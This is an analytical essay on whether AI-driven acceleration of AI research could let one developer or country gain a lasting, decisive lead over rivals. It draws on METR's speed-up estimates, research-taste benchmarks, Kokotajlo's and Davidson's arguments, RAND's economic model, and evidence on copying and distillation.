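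The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

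The result depends heavily on which models are included in the calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

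When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either way, the field seems to have sped up by less than Anthropic alone. A company that started behind the frontier and caught up would also show a faster rise than the field, even if it didn't end up ahead.

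METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. This is a judgement, since nobody can observe the same company in the same year without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not generalise well to messier work. He also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

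The result was larger than some specialists had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What a doubling implies about the bottleneck

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her calculation goes like this:

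1. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms sped up, they had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
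3. Because improvements get harder to find, the gain in labour has to keep growing to keep up the faster pace, and by October it may have needed to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, according to Cotra. She compares a tenfold gain to having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate. These self-reports are weak evidence, because software developers in an earlier METR trial, described by Kwa, thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

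With equal weights and an elasticity of σ = 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic research. If AI labour made algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the bottleneck must have been looser than these values imply. Davidson similarly concludes that a doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen from economists. This assumes that Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments did not also start to grow much faster, since more chips would raise the limit on the speed-up.

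Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and has always found a later bottleneck more plausible than an earlier one. A company with better AI can begin by fixing bugs before a run starts, cancelling runs that are clearly failing and dropping experiments whose results would not change its plans. Once it has cut out this waste, more labour may save much less compute. The leader would then gain a lot at first and less from each later model, unless later models also became better at choosing experiments.

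### Choosing better experiments

Researchers call this ability research taste. Good taste has the same effect as extra compute, because a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours to reach a result can do twice as much with the same chips.

Better taste helps most when chips are scarce compared with labour. In the formula with σ = 0.5, if better taste makes compute go 2.3 times as far, output rises by 39% when labour and compute both start at 1. If the company already has ten times the labour, the same improvement slightly more than doubles output, because a shortage of chips was holding back nearly all the work. Writing code faster would do little for such a company.

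*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems like those that AI companies work on. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the outcome. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

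Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the 20 models tested. It was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small or very large. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

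When Jaffe and Sherburn looked at final scores instead, they found that performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such change of pace. One possible reason is that the last improvements on a problem take a great deal of compute. A model that scores only slightly higher than the experts may then reach the experts' score with far less compute than the experts used. If so, the three-month doubling describes how little compute models need to match good human work, and progress beyond that level may be slower.

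The experiments in TasteVal were also small. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 40 hours comes to roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the 10²⁶ in Kaplan's post. It is unknown whether models would be equally good at choosing experiments near the frontier, where the bottleneck is likely to be tightest.

TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, but a research leader also has to decide which problems are worth solving. Models seem weaker at that. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test favours human choices, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 earns no credit.

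Even experts often disagree about what makes a good proposal. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled by experienced researchers, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Feedback this noisy makes it harder to train a model to choose projects, or to tell when it has become better than people at choosing them.

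In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with METR's findings, because AI can double the pace of research while people still make some of the important decisions. For now, a leader needs good researchers as well as a good model, so a follower with better researchers can close some of the gap.

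### What a few months' lead in research models is worth

A leader gains on its followers only if its research speeds up more than theirs. Followers have research models too, and those that don't build their own can buy access to many of the best ones. Opus 5.5 had already been released when Jaffe and Sherburn tested it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research. The leader's advantage is the gap between its best internal model and the best one a follower can use.

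TasteVal gives a rough way to estimate the effect of that gap. If efficiency doubles every three months, a company whose research model is three months ahead gets twice as much from each chip. The table shows how the advantage changes with the pace of improvement. The rows for 1.7 and 5 months use the ends of the confidence interval, and the last row uses the pace before December 2025.

| Time for efficiency to double | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead |
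|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 3.4 times the compute | 12 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 14 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

A three-month lead is worth much more than it used to be because models are improving faster. At the old pace of improvement, a follower could offset that lead with about 16% more chips, but now it needs twice as many chips.

Doubling effective compute raises research output by 41% at σ = 1, and by 83% at σ = 0.5 with ten times the original labour. In three months, the leader would do work that takes the follower between 4.2 and 5.5 months, a gain of roughly one to two and a half months. This estimate leaves out any advantage in coding, which would make the gain larger, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would make it smaller. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The leader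 might repeat the gain if it can use the extra months to build its next model sooner.

METR's figures for Anthropic (1.9) and for the field (1.4) are each relative to a different baseline, Anthropic's own past and the field's past, so the difference between them does not measure how much Anthropic gained on its rivals. The figures do suggest that several companies shared at least part of the acceleration.

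Access to a good model is also much less useful without chips. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A university or start-up can rent the same public model as a large developer but lack the chips to test most of the model's suggestions. The few followers with large supplies of chips are best placed to keep up. A follower with twice the leader's chips could match a leader whose research model is three months ahead. If it had half the leader's chips and a model three months behind, it would have only a quarter of the leader's effective compute for experiments.

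## When an early lead grows and when it fades

A leader that gains a month or two on its followers with each new model could keep adding to its lead, or could lose each gain before making the next. Premise 3 holds only if the gains add up, which means that what the leader learns must speed up its next steps by more than the followers can catch up. Whether they add up depends partly on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. In Bostrom's example, the follower stayed six months behind while the gap in capability became enormous.

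### Months that count as decades

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could come to dominate even if AI improved gradually and many developers took part. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate.

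Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He wrote that he was fairly confident about this history, though he was no historian. But a German army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because the world did not yet produce them in the amounts the army used.

In a simple model by Kokotajlo, a project can pull away from every rival while making only a small share of the world's discoveries. Each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with and discovers new ones fastest. Kokotajlo offered the model in response to the common objection that no single project can out-invent everyone else combined.

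During the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its machines from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would protect its technology better, because it has far fewer people to watch than a national economy and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also expected leaks to continue at roughly their present rate while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

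In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he compared to 15 to 150 years at the old pace. By his own multiplier, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the 30 years his argument depends on.

### Calendar lead and progress lead

Kokotajlo later wrote, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing two kinds of lead. A calendar lead is the time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. A progress lead is the amount of knowledge or capability that the leader has and the follower lacks. He compared the leader and follower to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

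Suppose the leader is one year ahead when research speeds up tenfold. If everyone keeps every discovery secret, the follower has to repeat all the leader's work. It stays a year behind, but a year of work now produces ten times as much progress as it used to.

Now suppose 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. In a year the leader gains ten units of progress, nine from public research and one from its own work. The follower gains the same nine, plus perhaps 0.9 from its own work, so the progress lead grows from 1 unit to 1.1. At 9.9 units a year, the follower takes about 40 days to make 1.1 units of progress.

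| Situation | Progress lead | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1 unit | 12 months |
| After it, with everything secret | 10 units | 12 months |
| After it, with 90% of new ideas public | 1.1 units | 40 days |

Kokotajlo had assumed that a leader could keep a lead of up to three years while everything sped up. He later corrected this, arguing that if the leader makes only a small part of the progress, doing so is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the 20th century.

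He still thought that a long enough lead would be decisive, and that a firm with about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such a lead. The example above partly supports this. If the leader makes three of its ten units itself and the follower makes only 0.3, the calendar lead falls to six months after one year but is back to about fifteen months after three. This result depends on the follower doing very little research of its own.

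One reader asked whether dominance would depend on the progress lead rather than the calendar lead. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If power comes from the progress lead, the leader in the second row of the table has become ten times as far ahead, though its calendar lead has not grown, while the leader in the third row has gained almost nothing.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

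The same question arises for whole economies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson compares two patterns of growth. If two countries both grow exponentially at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion forever. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can, might let a country turn output into more labour and labour into more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Davidson illustrates this with the formula:

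*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace. The table uses *k* = 0.03 and gives the leader an economy 10% larger than the follower's.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3 years |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 years |
| 25 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3 years |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 3 years |

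The follower stays three years behind, but the leader's economy goes from 10% larger than the follower's to eleven times larger, with nearly all of that change in the last five years. Output in the formula becomes infinite soon after year 30, so no real economy could follow it to the end. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument, because if countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

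Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy technologies the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so many of the new machines would be in other countries. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

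### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in the LessWrong comments on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo repeated his point that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology improves 100 times faster than today, a rival that needs a year to copy a product will have copied something long obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would be like having weapons from 50 years in the future. He added that a company whose research staff are all AIs has few people for a spy to recruit.

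Davidson replied that AI would also speed up copying. If it makes designing a new machine 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by at least as much, since the copier can study the finished machine. That holds if both sides have similar AI, but Kokotajlo was imagining a follower whose AI is six months older. Such a follower would copy machines faster than people can, but more slowly than the leader invents new ones.

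Davidson accepted that six months could be a very large advantage if AI were improving that quickly. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out eventually, after which the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots takes many more years, the follower could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial build-up to be so fast that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time the follower had comparable AI. Neither has evidence from a period of such growth, and they disagree largely about how fast factories can multiply.

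### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND in which some forces widen a lead and others close it. The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: the quality of their AI technology (*x*), how widely they deploy it (*z*), and their hardware (*h*). A fourth gap, *y*, is the difference in income.

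All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio, so a leader that is ten times as rich becomes a hundred times as rich.

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in *x* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × min(*z*, *h*)

change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

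change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | How far a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
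| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, everything depends on the other terms.

Experiments enter the model in two places. A positive λ₁ represents private research, where a better AI model helps its owner build the next one. β represents learning by doing, where real-world use acts as a very large field trial and millions of uses show what works, what breaks and what people want. The term min(*z*, *h*) means that a bloc learns only from the AI it runs. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can support, it learns nothing from the extra demand.

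The income gap, *y*, comes from differences in technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. When capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both blocs, *y* equals *x* + *z*, the combined gap in technology and deployment. When capital adjusts slowly, only 70% of that combined gap shows up in income at once. The rest follows over some years, so slow adjustment delays a growing lead but doesn't stop it.

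### Two worked cases

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. Only two equations matter:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Left alone, each gap would shrink, because λ₁ and λ₂ are negative here. But better technology leads to more deployment, and deployment leads to better technology. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. It wins if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two decay rates:

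βρ > λ₁λ₂

When both gaps decay at the same rate *d*, the solution has one part that changes at a rate of √(βρ) − *d* a year and another that always shrinks toward zero.

In a strong case, both decay rates are 0.2 and both cross-effects are 0.9. The product of the cross-effects is 0.81, above the 0.04 product of the decay rates. The growing part of the gap rises at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year. In a weak case, both decay rates are 0.25 and the cross-effects are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the cross-effects is 0.005, below the 0.0625 product of the decay rates. The part of the gap that fades most slowly shrinks at about 0.18 a year, so it halves in just under four years.

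The table starts both cases with a leader that has 22% more income (*x* and *z* are both 0.1) and assumes fast capital.

| Years after the head start | Income ratio, strong case | Income ratio, weak case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.1 |

With strong feedback, the lead passes 100 after about four and a half years. The size of the head start affects only how long this takes, and halving the starting gap adds a year. With weak feedback, even a very large head start fades.

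The follower could stop the strong flywheel only by copying continuously. If it stole the leader's best model and closed the technology gap completely, the leader would still be ahead in deployment. The growing part of the gap would halve, setting the leader back by about a year. To stop the gap from growing, the follower would have to keep halving the technology gap every two months (λ₁ below about −4).

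A shortage of hardware slows the loop, but it can also create a second one. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from it and earns more. With fast capital, this gap grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). In the strong case, if hardware gaps also decay at 0.2 a year and μ is 0.1, the growing part of the gap rises at 0.15 a year and doubles every four and a half years instead of every year. That gives a follower much more time, although the leader still pulls away.

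### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He counted how many runs converged, with the two blocs moving back towards equality, and how many reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20. A gap that large means the leader's economy has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

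| Head start | Runs that converge (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

The share of runs that converge barely changes with the length of the head start, as the equations imply. A longer head start only makes the initial gap larger, so more of the runs in which the gap grows pass the 100-fold mark in time.

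Technology was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on the flywheel alone, because a bloc that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

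He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Under the stronger of his two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower limits the leader's access to advanced chips and restricts its supply chains and new infrastructure. At medium strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 68% of the others. At full strength, it did so in 12% and 93%. The weaker policy, keeping the leader's products out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in under 1% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and at most 19% of the others.

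The difference comes from where each policy acts. Chip controls and trade restrictions weaken the links through deployment and hardware, but a self-reinforcing technology gap doesn't depend on either. Acting earlier helps somewhat, since strong denial stopped about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases when the follower began it while the gap was still small.

### What the percentages depend on

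These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 63% of the draws positive. Every positive value makes the gap grow, so this range guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (5%) of the other 1,500. Someone who thinks λ₁ has a one in ten chance of being positive could reweight these results and get an overall figure of about 13%, instead of the average of 51%.

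The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that AI software improves by a factor of four a year, that automating AI research makes this four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. The last figure is a guess, and how much the leader keeps is the point in dispute. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, whereas METR's figures suggest that several companies shared the recent acceleration.

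The calculation also differs from the model. It gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, but the model multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The lower limit of −0.30 may understate how fast rivals copy a leader's technology. At that value, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. Sytsma based the limit on studies of how fast research knowledge loses its value in ordinary industries, but AI may spread faster. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Nobody has measured β, the term for learning from real-world use. Sytsma writes that such effects have no empirical precedent, so he tried values from 0 to 1.

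Many of the runs that diverge do so very slowly. Between 16% and 38% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, had a growing gap but did not reach the 100-fold mark. In these runs, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. By Sytsma's definition such a leader has a decisive economic advantage, but 20 years is long enough for wars, new inventions or a change of government to matter more than the feedback.

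Every term also stays constant for all 20 years. If good ideas get harder to find, λ₁ could start positive and turn negative later. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then.

The model assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably, so nobody loses control of a system. It also leaves out alliances, although several followers that pool their markets and hardware might be the larger bloc, as Davidson's argument about trade suggests. The results on late policies for runs without self-reinforcing technology rest on only about 80 cases.

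Finally, the model tracks the ratio between the two blocs but not how fast either is growing, so even a 100-fold gap does not show how many months or years behind the follower is. A gap of that size is between six and seven doublings. The follower would reach the leader's present income in under seven years if its income doubled every year, and in under seven months if it doubled every month.

### How many steps ahead

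A growing lead also has to become large enough to matter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the idea of a finishing line, a level of capability that gives whoever reaches it power over everyone one level below. The paper suggests that there may be no single decisive step. For example, an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

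The calendar lead this requires depends on how long each level takes. If dominance takes fifteen levels and each takes two months, the leader has to be two and a half years ahead. If each takes a week, fifteen weeks is enough. A six-month lead equals three levels at the slower pace and 26 at the faster one. Kokotajlo's argument therefore holds only conditionally. A lead of months can be decisive if progress is very fast and the follower still has to make most of that progress alone.

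Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such leads will be easy to build. If each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller improvement than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers may also be able to train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more efficient algorithms could open up a large lead if each new model finds better methods for training the next and these improvements don't get smaller with each step.

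They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. If new weapons take a year to reach mass production, a leader fifteen weeks ahead in AI would have few of them by the time its follower caught up.

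## What rivals can see and copy

Premise 4 is that followers cannot easily see or copy what the leader learns. Sytsma had to guess how much of a leader's gain its rivals copy, but measurements from 2026 show roughly how quickly followers match the models that leaders sell. Much less is known about the models that leaders keep private.

### From a rumour to the model itself

A rival may learn that an experiment is under way, that something works, or how it works. It may also get a model's outputs or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

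| What the rival gets | How it usually leaks | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| News that an experiment is under way | New data centres, large chip orders, hiring | Guess the purpose and run its own experiments |
| News that something works | Product releases, published results, accidents | Find the method |
| The method | Papers, staff who change jobs, gossip, stolen documents | Build and test its own version |
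| The model's outputs | Ordinary customer access | Train a model on them |
| The model's weights | Open release, theft | Find enough chips to run it |

Just learning that a competitor has succeeded can lead a company to try solving the same problem. Suppose a company can think of ten ways to solve a problem and tests them one at a time, taking two months for each. If exactly one works, finding it takes 11 months on average. Suppose the whole search costs $10 million, success is worth $30 million, and the company thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of the ten will work. The expected return is $6 million, so the company doesn't start. If a competitor's success convinces it that one of the ten must work, the expected return rises to $30 million and it starts the search, which still takes 11 months on average. A hint about which method the competitor used would cut that to two months.

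Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough makes others realise that they can do it too and put much more effort into it.

Better AI also makes it cheaper to find out how something works once you know that it does. Firefox's developers publish the code of some security fixes before users receive the update, and a fix is a strong clue to the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A finished AI product reveals much less than published code, so a rival would have more to work out.

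### Private runs and public trials

Large purchases and buildings are hard to hide. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter limits on China's access to American chips, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which analysts based on the two companies' product plans. Secret purchases can also come to light. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

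Renting chips leaves fewer traces. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law doesn't cover this because it applies to the sale of chips, not their remote use.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train one large model, run a thousand small experiments or serve customers. Kaplan said that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, which suggests they can infer little. A rival that knows where a data centre is might try to sabotage it, but wouldn't know the result of any run there.

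Even people with access to a company's results can find them hard to interpret. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. A spy who copied that evidence might have the same doubts.

Field trials and deployment are public by nature. Other states can track a missile or detect a nuclear explosion from far away, and anyone can film a robot on a public street. When a company releases a model, a competitor can buy access the same day, measure what it can do and start collecting its outputs. Rivals therefore have a reason to wait for someone else's results instead of paying for their own tests.

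The developer also learns things from deployment that rivals can't see, such as which answers users accepted or corrected. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate, possibly by training directly on this kind of feedback. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't see what users do with the model on their own computers.

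### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can stay close to the frontier. Several Chinese companies are in a similar position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with less compute can invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models to improve its own. But none of this narrows the gap if the leader benefits just as much.

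Having few chips can encourage invention. A company with small training runs can try risky ideas because a failure wastes little compute, and DeepSeek is known for methods that save compute. However, developers need compute to find out which ideas work, and Epoch AI reports that most of their compute spending goes to experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), also help more as training runs get bigger.

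Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks the companies with more compute will probably invent faster.

Copying has worked well in some cases. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein program, a small academic team built a similar one, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not the details, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out. On a common measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train as AlphaFold 2.

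Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, and several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. These times make copying look faster than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

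Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In one economic study, a firm's market value rose by only 2 to 3% when other firms in similar fields spent 10% more on research. This result doesn't suggest a tenfold effect, though it isn't a direct measure of AI progress. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their work.

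MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy a finished recipe, they would need few experiments. Some of the experiments may be for their own inventions, but the amount of experimentation suggests that a follower has to repeat much of the leader's trial and error even when it knows roughly what the leader did.

### What distillation saves

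Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to distil R1 into smaller models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

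The price is low too. Figures in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so 100 billion tokens would cost at most $2 million. By comparison, leading companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

How much ability a distilled model keeps depends on its size and on the task. The table shows how models of different sizes performed after DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. AIME and MATH contain competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters the model uses at a time.

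| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. The smallest model's GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A follower that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much it had copied.

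Evidence on broader ability is limited. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training data. Its developers also made improvements unrelated to distillation, so distillation alone reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred the full model only about 56% of the time. The small model does noticeably worse on some other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

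Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, but not ten times. If it were four times as effective, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have the equivalent of 40% of the leader's compute. The follower would still need to do its own reinforcement learning to match the leader's reasoning across many kinds of task.

Epoch AI concludes that a follower probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage by inventing, copying and distilling combined. It calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a follower doing so, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also says leaders could widen the gap by using AI to speed up their own research. In April 2026, seven months before METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, Epoch AI thought these gains might be noticeable but were not yet transformative.

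### How far behind followers are

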